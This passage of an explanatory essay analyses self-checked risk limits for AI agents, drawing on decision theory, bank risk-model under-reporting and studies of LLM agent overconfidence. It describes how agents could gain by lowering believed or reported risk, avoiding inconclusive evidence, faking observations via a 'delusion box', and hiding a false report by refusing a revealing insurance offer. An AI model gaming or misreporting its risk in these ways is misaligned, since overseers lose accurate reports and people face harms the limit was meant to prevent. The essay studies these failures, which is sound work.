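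The rule gives little protection against harms to which the agent's models assign a tiny probability, and none against harms they can't represent. In this example it multiplies the odds of harm by e^(400/λ), or about 14 when λ is 150. That raises plan B's risk from 0.8% to about 10%, which is more than enough, but it raises a risk of one in a billion to only 14 in a billion and leaves a risk of zero at zero. This last point holds generally in the theory of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, where anything that all the structured models rule out stays ruled out.

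It also doesn't correct a ranking that all the models share. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that if every structured model makes one event at least as likely as another, an agent using this version of the rule will be at least as willing to bet on the first event as on the second. So if two plans have the same reward and the same possible harm, the agent will choose the one that is safer under all its models, even if the other is actually safer.

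### When the concern fades

In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) makes the agent's concern that its models are wrong depend on the evidence. The agent updates its beliefs about the structured models by Bayes' rule. At each point it also compares the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting structured model with their likelihood under the best-fitting distribution from a much wider set. Its concern, which plays the role of 1/λ, is the logarithm of the ratio of the second likelihood to the first, divided by the number of observations and by a constant c. The concern fades if the structured models explain the data well.

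Lanzani gives an example of what happens without such concern. An agent can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 90% and 40%. The 40% hypothesis has the lower divergence (0.08 against 0.31), so the agent learns to bet on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per round forever. Under Lanzani's rule, the agent stays concerned because its model fits poorly, and it eventually stays out for any c below 0.2. With c at 0.1, for example, it comes to value the bet on tails at about −0.19.

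Lanzani shows that for a suitable c, an agent following the rule gets a long-run average payoff at least about as high as what it could have guaranteed itself, even if all its models are wrong. If one of them is nearly right, its long-run average payoff is close to the best possible. In some problems, rules that are consistently more lenient or more demanding fail to achieve both results. In the long run, an agent that is too lenient behaves as if it had no concern at all, while one that is too demanding prepares for the worst outcome its models don't exclude.

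The proof assumes that the same structured model fits best whatever the agent does, so it doesn't cover cases in which the agent learns nothing about one action by trying another, as with the agent that skips its audits. In an earlier version of the paper, Lanzani described the second property more modestly, as no loss beyond what such learning traps cause.

The fading is a problem for harms that haven't happened yet. Suppose an agent's model puts the risk of a harm at 0.01% when it is really 0.5%. The first 100 runs have a 61% chance of passing without harm. If they do, the average log-likelihood ratio is only 0.0001, so the agent has almost no concern left. If one of the 100 runs had caused the harm, the ratio would be about 0.036, or 360 times as high. The agent's concern therefore rises only after the harm has occurred. That delay is acceptable for a lost bet or a bad quarter's sales,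 but not for a harm that the agent can't undo.

Even then, the agent's concern about its model may not last. Lanzani describes a central bank whose model explains the effects of a cautious policy well but not those of an aggressive one. While the bank is cautious, its concern fades, and it eventually tries the aggressive policy. The results surprise it, so its concern returns and it becomes cautious again. An agent with a dangerous plan could go through the same cycle, causing some harm each time it tries the plan. Lanzani's guarantees don't exclude this, because they are about average payoffs over an unlimited number of rounds, and the effect of any single disaster on that average shrinks to zero.

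A designer could keep the concern from falling below a fixed level for the harm named in the risk limit, and let it fade for everything else. The agent would then sometimes turn down a safe plan even though its model was right, and so lose the second of Lanzani's two properties. That loss may be worth accepting when the harm is irreversible, but the designer can't determine from the agent's record of success how high the fixed level should be.

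## When does an agent gain by believing that its risk is low?

In the examples so far, the agent has underestimated risks by accident, through luck in its search or gaps in its world model. But an agent can also gain from a low estimate. Suppose the hospital's agent at first correctly estimates plan B's risk at 3% and has a self-checked limit of 1%. It must take plan A and earn 10. If it believed that plan B's risk was 1%, it could take plan B and earn 15, so the false belief would gain it 5.

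The agent gains only if the limit is binding, meaning it rules out a plan the agent would otherwise prefer. Under a limit of 4%, the agent could take plan B with its correct belief, so a false belief would not increase its reward. The gain also depends on the harm reducing the agent's reward little or not at all.

### The price of a belief

The gain is easier to measure if the agent may choose between the plans at random. Plan A has a 0.5% risk, and choosing plan B instead adds 5 to the reward and 2.5 percentage points to the risk. An agent with correct beliefs can therefore choose plan B at most 20% of the time if it is to keep its overall risk within 1%, and it then earns 11 on average.

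In optimisation theory, the Lagrange multiplier of a constraint, written λ, is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the constraint loosens. Here it is 5/2.5, or 2 per percentage point. Removing a percentage point of believed risk has the same effect as raising the limit by a point, so λ is also the price of belief. The agent behaves as if it were maximising

reward − λ × (believed risk − ε),

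and the only part of this that it can improve without changing its plan is the believed risk.

The table shows what happens as the agent lowers its estimate for plan B below what the evidence supports.

| Believed risk of plan B | Chance of choosing plan B | Expected reward | Overall risk as the agent sees it | True overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 11 | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 33% | 11.7 | 1% | 1.3% |
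| 1.5% | 50% | 12.5 | 1% | 1.75% |
| 1% | 100% | 15 | 1% | 3% |

Every row meets the self-checked limit. The agent also gains more per percentage point as it lowers its risk estimate for plan B towards 1%. Near 3%, it gains 0.4 per point, because it rarely uses that plan. Just above 1%, it gains 10 per point. Below 1%, it gains nothing more, because the limit no longer restricts its choice.

An agent whose reward already included the damage would have no motive to shade its risk estimate down. If losing records cost it 400, plan B would be worth 5 less to it than plan A, and it could foresee that believing in a 1% risk would lead it to choose the worse plan. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) show in *Optimal Expectations* that when rational beliefs already lead to the best actions, any change in actions caused by a distorted belief is a loss. In the example, the gain from shading disappears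 once losing records costs at least 200, which equals the multiplier of 2 per percentage point, or 200 per unit of probability.

### Today's belief or tomorrow's

Whether the agent can collect the 5 depends on which of its beliefs the limit applies to. If the limit applies to whatever the agent believes when it acts, the policy "lower my estimate for plan B to 1%, then carry out plan B" is acceptable, because by the time the agent wipes the first disk, it sincerely believes the risk is 1%.

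The limit could instead apply to the whole policy, including any step that changes the agent's belief, with the risk calculated from what the agent believes today. Today the agent believes that plan B loses records 3% of the time, so the limit rules the policy out, whatever the agent may believe tomorrow.

This resembles the choice between conditional and total probabilities that Charnes and colleagues described. In their two-stage problems, the planner makes some decisions immediately and others after observing a random quantity, such as the first month's demand. A conditional constraint uses the probabilities given that observation, while a total constraint uses the probabilities at the outset, averaged over everything the planner might observe. But their planner calculates conditional probabilities from a known distribution, so it cannot shade its estimates. The average of its possible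 future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal its present estimate. If a test has a two-thirds chance of lowering an estimate from 3% to 1%, it must have a one-third chance of raising it to 7%. So if an agent is sure that its estimate will fall from 3% to 1%, it does not expect the drop to come from learning something.

Relying on today's belief still leaves three gaps. If today's belief is already wrong, as with the agent that puts plan B's risk at 0.8%, plan B passes the limit without any shading. If the agent replans each morning using that morning's belief, the check misses whatever lowered its estimate overnight. And today's belief can rule out only the shading that the agent foresees. Suppose an agent plans to retrain its world model tonight and act on the new model's predictions tomorrow. If it expects the retraining to make the model more accurate, it would approve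 that policy even if the retraining will make the model too optimistic.

### Why the agent may prefer not to look

A limit on the agent's belief when it acts can also discourage the agent from gathering evidence, even if the agent never distorts anything. Suppose that plan B, in another building, does harm only if a hazard such as a faulty power unit is present, in which case it always loses records. The agent correctly puts the probability of the hazard at 0.8%. It can inspect the unit for free and find out for certain whether the hazard is present.

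If the agent doesn't look, it is allowed to take plan B, because 0.8% is below the limit, and it earns 15. If it looks, it will find no hazard 99.2% of the time and take plan B. The other 0.8% of the time it will have to take plan A. Its expected reward is then 0.992 × 15 + 0.008 × 10, or 14.96. Looking would cut the risk from 0.8% to 0.004%, but it would also lower the agent's expected reward by 0.04.

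In economics, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding, and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from an imperfect test. Neither can be negative for someone who maximises expected utility without a risk limit, because they can always ignore what they learn. The hospital's agent can't ignore what it learns, because its new belief determines which actions its limit allows.

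Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which a chance constraint makes the expected value of sample information (EVSI) negative and that of perfect information (EVPI) even lower, so 0 > EVSI > EVPI. The hospital example can produce the same ordering. If the inspection detects only half of all faulty units and never gives a false alarm, the agent loses 0.02 by inspecting, compared with 0.04 when the inspection is perfect.

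Inconclusive evidence can reduce the agent's expected reward far more than a perfect inspection can. Suppose a free test is equally likely to raise the estimate to 1.2% or lower it to 0.4%. The agent would have to take plan A half the time, so its expected reward would fall to 12.5. An agent that instead counted lost records as a loss of 400 would lose nothing by this test, because it would prefer plan B at either estimate. The loss from a perfect inspection can never exceed 1% of the difference in reward between the plans, but the loss from some weak tests can approach 80%. An agent under such a limit therefore has most reason to avoid evidence that is suggestive but not conclusive, which is often the only kind available about rare harms.

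The incentive reverses when the estimate is above the limit. If the probability of the hazard were 3%, the agent could not take plan B without inspecting first, and a perfect inspection would raise its expected reward from 10 to 14.85. The agent would therefore investigate until its estimate fell below 1%, at which point it would have a reason to stop.

Blau's example started a long dispute. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, objected that he had only sketched his wider criticisms of their approach. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared chance constraints with models in which the planner can take corrective action at a cost, and judged chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". LaValle's *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) compared the best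 attainable results under different assumptions about what the planner learns.

Jagannathan had meanwhile tried to remove the anomaly by giving the planner a utility function. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, answered that this creates a different problem, so Blau isn't refuted if information behaves normally in that problem. Jagannathan (1987), in *Response*, offered a counterexample to a result that he thought LaValle's argument needed. In the same issue, Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

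LaValle's point holds for the hospital. If the agent's penalty for losing records is 400, the perfect inspection is worth about 3.1 to it, and any penalty above about 5 makes looking worthwhile. But such an agent weighs the harm against the reward, whereas it was instructed to "keep the risk below 1%".

The anomaly comes from a conflict with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when they will get the chosen option only if some event occurs, and everything else stays the same. If the agent knows that the hazard is present, it must choose plan A over plan B. Before it looks, though, it prefers always taking plan B to taking plan A when the hazard is present and plan B otherwise.

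If the whole policy must meet the limit under today's belief, the agent has no reason to avoid the inspection, because it can inspect the unit and take plan B whatever it finds. The policy's total risk is still 0.8%. This is the most serious gap in that reading, since the agent could wipe the disks after discovering that it will certainly lose records and still be within the limit. With a 3% hazard, the policy with the highest reward is to inspect the unit, take plan B if the unit is sound, and also take plan B in about a third of the cases where it is faulty, which uses up the permitted 1%.

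### Optimism that comes from training

Training an agent's world model for reward can make the model optimistic as a side effect. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model that predicts how its environment responds to actions, then uses the predictions to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Developers usually train the model for accuracy and only the policy for reward. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note that a more accurate model doesn't always produce a better policy, because small errors in critical situations can do more damage than large ones elsewhere. They therefore derived a single objective for training both.

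The model that maximises this objective differs from the true one whenever outcomes are partly random. Let p(τ) be the true probability of a trajectory τ, which is a sequence of states and actions, and let R(τ) be its total reward, which must be positive. The best model gives the trajectory the probability

q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / (the sum of p × R over all trajectories).

Suppose a run of plan B earns a reward of 15 if it goes well and 3 if it loses records. The true risk of losing records is 3%, but the model's probability is 0.03 × 3 / (0.97 × 15 + 0.03 × 3), or 0.6%, so plan B would pass a 1% limit checked against this model. If losing records didn't affect the reward, the model would keep the correct 3%. A large penalty therefore makes this bias worse, even though it removes an agent's motive to shade its risk estimate, because the model gives a disaster less probability when its reward is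 lower.

Eysenbach and colleagues correct for the bias by changing the reward that the policy maximises to

(1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ),

where r is the ordinary reward, γ is the discount factor (the weight of each step relative to the one before) and p and q are the true and modelled probabilities of the next state. The middle term penalises the policy for relying on events that the model makes too likely. In the example, which has one step and so a γ of zero, the biased model predicts an average reward of 14.93, although the true average is 14.64. With the correction, a good run counts as 15 × 0.97/0.994 and a bad one as 3 × 0.03/0.0061 (before taking logarithms). Both come to 14.64.

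The corrected objective never overstates the true expected reward, but the model's probabilities remain optimistic. An agent that read the risk of losing records directly from the model would still get 0.6%. It would have to multiply this by p/q to recover the 3%, and it doesn't know p. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier, a second network that learns to tell real events from the model's predictions. Their guarantee holds only if this classifier is as good as possible.

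The first test of the method used a 10 × 10 grid where random disturbances push the agent in every direction equally often. In the learned model, the disturbances pushed the agent towards its goal. This helped it learn, and it solved the task faster than a standard algorithm with a correct model. In a second grid, the model was too coarse to represent the obstacles properly. The correction kept the agent away from places where the model was wrong, while an agent without the correction tried to go through a wall.

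In larger experiments with simulated robots, the researchers left the correction out of the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration and reduced performance. In one of the learned models, a puck moved towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. In another, a running robot was more likely than in reality to stay upright after tripping. The true dynamics in these tasks have no randomness, so in theory the model should have been exact. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the bias to the networks' limited capacity. The method still did about as well on three locomotion tasks as a leading alternative whose model was trained for accuracy, and it did better on four manipulation tasks. A developer who looked only at task performance would see no sign that the model's probabilities were wrong.

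None of these agents had a risk limit. If a developer added one, used the model to check it during training, and adjusted the model to increase reward − λ × (modelled risk − ε), each adjustment would tend to lower the modelled risk. This pressure would be proportional to λ, the same multiplier as before, and would apply even to harms that don't affect the reward. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports a related effect in language models, whose motivated reasoning steadily increased when reinforcement learning rewarded choices that conflicted with written rules.

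### Choosing to be deceived

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would deliberately tamper with their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and argued informally for most of their conclusions.

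A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward signal, programs the box to show it the maximum reward at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do this once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an agent that expects 0.8, the threshold is about 83%. An agent designed to observe a goal being achieved uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent designed to predict its inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent designed to seek knowledge doesn't use the box constantly, because it can't learn about the world outside from observations it has faked.

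The reinforcement-learning agent can leave everything except the reward signal unchanged, so it still sees the world accurately. None of these agents needs to believe anything false, because each wants certain observations and knows how it will get them.

An agent that reasons correctly can't lower its own risk estimate with evidence that it remembers forging. If the hospital's agent fills the error log with false reports of success, it still knows that plan B has a 3% risk. The forgery helps only if the limit depends on the log, or if the agent can also erase its memory of the forgery.

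*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that agents value states of the world as their learned model represents them, rather than their raw observations. Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward signal directly. The proposal would remove the motive to fake observations, but it requires an accurate model. In the paper's example, someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. A risk limit that the agent checks itself has the same weakness, because it refers to harm as the agent's model represents it.

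Brunnermeier and Parker's theory does involve false beliefs. They assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things, and that people's beliefs maximise their average well-being over time, including this enjoyment. Suppose someone can put effort a into a project that pays 1,000a if it succeeds, and the effort costs 500a². If the chance of success is 50%, the best effort is 0.5, which has an expected value of 125. Someone who believes the chance is 60% will put in 0.6 and look forward to 180, though the true expected value is 120. The bias raises the value they anticipate by 55 and lowers the true expected value by 5. If they believed the chance was 51%, the anticipated value would rise by about 5 and the true expected value would fall by only 0.05.

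For small biases, the gain is proportional to the bias (a first-order gain), and the loss is proportional to its square (a second-order loss). Some optimism therefore almost always helps the agent, though less when mistakes do more harm. Brunnermeier and Parker use this to explain why people buy lottery tickets and other gambles with a small chance of a large prize. Their agents can't believe in impossible events.

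The loss is so small because the person starts from the best level of effort, where slight changes hardly matter. An agent under a binding limit doesn't start from such a point. If it lowers its estimate for plan B from 3% to 2.9%, its reward rises from 11 to about 11.04 and its true overall risk rises from 1% to about 1.02%. Both increases are roughly proportional to the change in its estimate, and it isn't penalized for the added risk. Its motive also differs, because it gains from the actions that the false belief permits, whereas Brunnermeier and Parker's people gain from the belief itself.

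A model by Akerlof and Dickens (1982), which Brunnermeier and Parker cite, is closer to the hospital's problem. Workers with accurate beliefs choose an industry, knowing that they will later play down the hazards of their job to reduce their fear. They may then fail to invest in safety equipment. Because these workers foresee that they will understate the risk, a limit based on their initial belief could allow for it. The people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model could not predict this change, because their beliefs are distorted unconsciously.

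### False beliefs and false reports

If the hospital compares the agent's stated estimate with the limit, the agent does not need to deceive itself. It can state 1% while knowing that the risk is 3%, then take plan B and earn the same 5. A rule that the whole policy must be acceptable under today's belief does not prevent this unless whoever applies the rule can find out what the agent believes.

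An agent that wants a false belief about the risk starts with an accurate one and a plan to change it, so someone who inspected its plans early enough could discover this. An agent whose optimism comes from training may never have had an accurate belief or planned to change one. If asked for the risk, it would sincerely answer 1%. An agent that misreports the risk still has the correct figure and may use it in its other decisions.

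Those other decisions could sometimes expose a false report. Suppose the hospital offers the agent insurance that costs 2 and pays 100 if plan B loses records. An agent that believes the risk is 1% would expect to lose 1 by buying it, while one that believes the risk is 3% would expect to gain 1, so buying it would contradict a reported risk of 1%. But an agent that believed 3%, reported 1% and understood the purpose of the offer would turn it down, giving up an expected gain of 1 to protect a gain of 5.

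## Do banks and AI agents underestimate the risks they assess themselves?

Large banks have been in much the same position as the hospital's agent since the late 1990s. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its business with capital (roughly, shareholders' money) so that it can absorb losses. A riskier business needs more capital, and regulators let large banks measure much of the risk with their own models. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money, so the bank saves money by reporting a lower risk, and it saves most when capital is scarce. Researchers can compare these reports with what happened later, which makes banks the best-documented case of self-assessed risk.

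### Counting the bad days

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $50 million at 99% confidence, its model gives a 1% chance of losing more than that tomorrow. This is a chance constraint in reverse, because the probability is fixed and the bank reports the loss. The rules of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, normally required a bank to hold capital for trading risk equal to its ten-day VaR, averaged over the past 60 days, times a multiplier of at least three.

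The Committee added a backtest in 1996 to discourage banks from reporting VaR that was too low. A day on which a bank loses more than its reported VaR is called an exception, and regulators count the exceptions over 250 trading days. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | None |
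| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | The bank must show that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | The regulator may forbid the bank to use its model |

So few events are weak evidence of whether a model is accurate. An accurate model has an 11% chance of ending up outside the green zone, while one whose VaR is exceeded twice as often as it should be has a 44% chance of staying inside. The higher multiplier is also a weak deterrent. If losses follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its VaR by a fifth will have about eight exceptions a year, which raises its multiplier to 3.75. It then needs capital of 0.8 × 3.75, or 3, times its true VaR, the same as if it had reported accurately. Apart from trouble with its regulator, the bank loses nothing by understating its VaR, and it needs a fifth less capital until the exceptions add up.

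Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for signs that banks use this opportunity. They collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but it shouldn't have more exceptions, so exceptions are a better sign of under-reporting than losses are. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. This result accounts for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them. The researchers roughly calculate that the increase corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%. In the last quarter of 2008, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the same difference in equity was associated with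 4.35 more exceptions.

Banks that were short of capital may have had more exceptions simply because their models worked badly in the crisis. To rule this out, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones, since a bank that expects to be in the yellow zone anyway has less to lose from another exception. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because a bank that has just had several exceptions probably does have a worse model, turbulent markets tend to stay turbulent, and only 24 observations fell on the yellow side. A more telling result is that the link between low equity and exceptions was stronger for banks with large trading businesses, which had more to gain. Banks with less equity also raised their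 reported VaR less after markets became volatile.

For much of the period, however, the banks were too cautious. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter, but the banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. From 2007 to 2009, they averaged 1.52. Begley and colleagues suggest that fear of the yellow zone may explain the early caution. Another possible reason is that banks typically estimated volatility from the past one to three years, which makes VaR too high when markets calm down and too low when they become more volatile. The banks look well calibrated over all twelve years, so a regulator who checked only the average would have missed that they underestimated risk from 2007 to 2009, when the estimates mattered most.

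### Two estimates for one borrower

A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. From 2007, German banks could use their own estimates to set how much capital to hold against a loan, but regulators had to approve the models one portfolio at a time. The banks also estimated default probabilities for loans still under the old rules, where the estimates didn't affect capital. Two banks that lent to the same firm could therefore be estimating the same probability with different incentives.

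Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared estimates for the same firm in the same year at the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach. Estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that didn't. The averages for 2008 to 2012 show a similar pattern.

| | Estimate sets the capital | Estimate doesn't set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
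| Actual defaults, range over the years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans in the first column, an increase of 76%. The estimates that had no effect on capital were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew more than they reported, because they charged more for the loans they rated as safer. Like an agent that buys insurance against a risk it has just called negligible, they seem to have used a better estimate when their own money was at stake. (The researchers inferred the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only some of the loans.)

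But banks don't seem to have simply lowered their estimates, since the estimate for an existing loan didn't change significantly when the loan moved to the new rules. Banks underestimated risk more for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans issued in the year before. The difference was 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The models used under the new rules were better than the others at ranking borrowers by risk, so a supervisor who tested only the ranking would have preferred them even though their estimates were too low.

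In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one borrower, and each reports its own estimate of the risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used US data on 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013 to measure how far 15 banks' estimates were from the median for each loan. Banks with a main capital ratio one percentage point lower gave estimates that were 0.07 percentage points lower on average, compared with a typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached one percentage point. The link was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about whom there is more public information, which leaves banks less room for discretion. The comparison shows which banks were more optimistic than others, but not whose estimates were correct.

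The two studies disagree about which borrowers' risk banks should under-report most. Behn and colleagues expected and found the strongest under-reporting for safe borrowers, because a small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected and found it for risky borrowers, because a bank needs a larger cut there to save the same amount. Both can be right, since the German study measured proportional differences and the American one measured percentage points. Cutting an estimate of 0.4% by a quarter lowers it by 0.1 points, while cutting an estimate of 4% by a tenth lowers it by 0.4 points. But if opposite patterns can both count as signs of an incentive, neither is strong evidence alone. The more convincing evidence is that, in both studies, banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower than banks with more capital.

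Banks can disagree about risk for reasons other than a wish to save capital. Firestone and Rezende (*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, 2013) found that nine large American banks gave very different default probabilities to the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (*Banking on Disagreement*) trace such differences to credit models and private information as well as incentives.

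### A floor on what a bank can save

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much capital banks can save by using their own models. A bank's risk-weighted assets are its loans and other assets, each counted in proportion to its risk. Under the agreement, the total must be at least 72.5% of what standard formulas would give. If the formulas give 100 and the bank's models give 50, the bank must use 72.5, so it gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. The European Union began applying this floor at 50% in January 2025, and its rules raise it in steps to 72.5% in 2030.

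The floor works without anyone finding out which estimates are false, but it penalises a bank whose assets really are very safe. It also permits moderate under-reporting. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49% for loans under the banks' own models and 61.6% for loans under the standard approach. The first figure is about 80% of the second, so a floor of 72.5% might not have affected the average loan at all. (This is only a rough guide, because the loans in the two groups differed and the Committee has since revised the standard formulas.)

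### Agents that forecast their own success

Most studies of AI agents ask the agent how likely it is to succeed at a task, but give it nothing to gain from its answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test that requires changes to several files of real software. For each of three models, one agent did the work and another agent using the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read the code but not run it. In a final variant, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

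| Average estimated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

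Only one of the eighteen estimates was too low. Late in the task, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success at 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%, but it went back up to 61% after seeing the finished work. Confidence fell during the task about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so an operator who stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell would have stopped successful runs about as often as failed ones.

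Seeing the finished work may even have made the estimates less informative. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible solution, the agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. For all three models, the estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary estimates made afterwards, although the differences were not statistically significant.

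Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence of all three models, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions equally. Looking for bugs left an average gap of 30 percentage points between estimated and actual success rates. A simple statistical correction, based on how the original estimates compared with the results, cut the gap to about 1 point. Such a correction needs a record of outcomes, so it can't help with kinds of tasks or harm that haven't come up before.

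Asking several models doesn't solve the problem when they share the same bias. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the task on whether the work would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. A rule that uses the highest risk estimate from such a group would offer little protection.

Other studies report similar results for different tasks. Halfway through long tasks, the agents in *Last Step Matters* (2026) had an average confidence of 77% but a success rate of 31%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. Before starting, the models generally expected to complete nearly everything. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but generally still overestimated how much they would complete.

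### Newer models and experience

Newer models are not reliably better at predicting their own success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed on 1,140 short Python tasks. All were overconfident. The more capable Claude models were less so, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. On 499 longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than others. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell instead, perhaps because they prompted the agent to look for signs of confusion.

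Larger models seem to predict their own success more accurately on ordinary tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41. Every model lowered its estimates on the harder of two sets of tasks, but by less than its success rate fell. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) likewise found that larger models' stated confidence was more accurate on standard tasks but still far from accurate on hard ones. A model's estimate of how much effort a task would take predicted success better than its stated confidence did. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), giving agents more information also reduced the error in their estimates, while the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

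Barkan and colleagues offered models nine work contracts in a row to see whether experience helps. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so a model that accepted every contract would break even. The models could see the results of their earlier contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. It had become more selective but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. After failing about half the time, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

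Many of the larger models also turned down more contracts than their estimates alone would justify. This caution partly offsets overconfidence when an agent makes its own decisions, but not when someone else compares the agent's estimate with a risk limit.

### Error, incentive or both

The bank studies could compare banks that had more to gain from a low estimate with banks that had less. Most agent studies have no such comparison, so they show that the estimates are wrong without showing that the agent benefits. Some evidence points to error rather than self-interest. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and let models decline to answer. The models' stated confidence did not respond to the penalty, and they almost never declined, even when the best strategy was to decline often. A model that adjusted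 its confidence to its own advantage should have responded to the penalty.

Two studies from October 2026 did give agents a reason to exaggerate. In *The Confidence Game*, an agent repeatedly reports its confidence to a user who can't fully check its work and who decides how far to trust it. Language models severely inflated the confidence they reported in nearly every situation. On real tasks, the incentive made their reports less accurate and less informative. This study is the closest counterpart to the German bank data because it shows what an incentive adds to existing errors.

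*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups of agents in which a more confident report could affect which agent was chosen. The agents systematically inflated their confidence, but the inflation fell substantially when the researchers helped them work out what each report would earn under payment rules meant to reward accuracy. At least some of the inflation therefore came from agents misjudging what their reports would earn.

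The agents' estimates were far too optimistic even with nothing at stake, whereas the German banks' estimates were roughly right or slightly too cautious when the banks had no capital to save. A binding risk limit would give agents a reason to lower risk estimates that are already too low.

These results can't be applied directly to a 1% limit. A failed program is usually not a serious harm, and 100 tasks are too few to check an estimated risk of 1%. The gap in percentage points can also become misleadingly small as agents improve. After its tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex in effect estimated a 27% chance of failure, when the true rate was 65%, or 2.4 times as high. An agent that estimates a 1% risk when the true risk is 3% is off by only two points, but the true risk is three times its estimate. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time can overstate its success rate by three points at most, but its 3%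 failure rate would still exceed a 1% limit.

### Developers as their own assessors

AI developers also estimate the risk of their own models, and they benefit from a low estimate if it lets them release a model sooner. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes risk reports on its models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed such reports.

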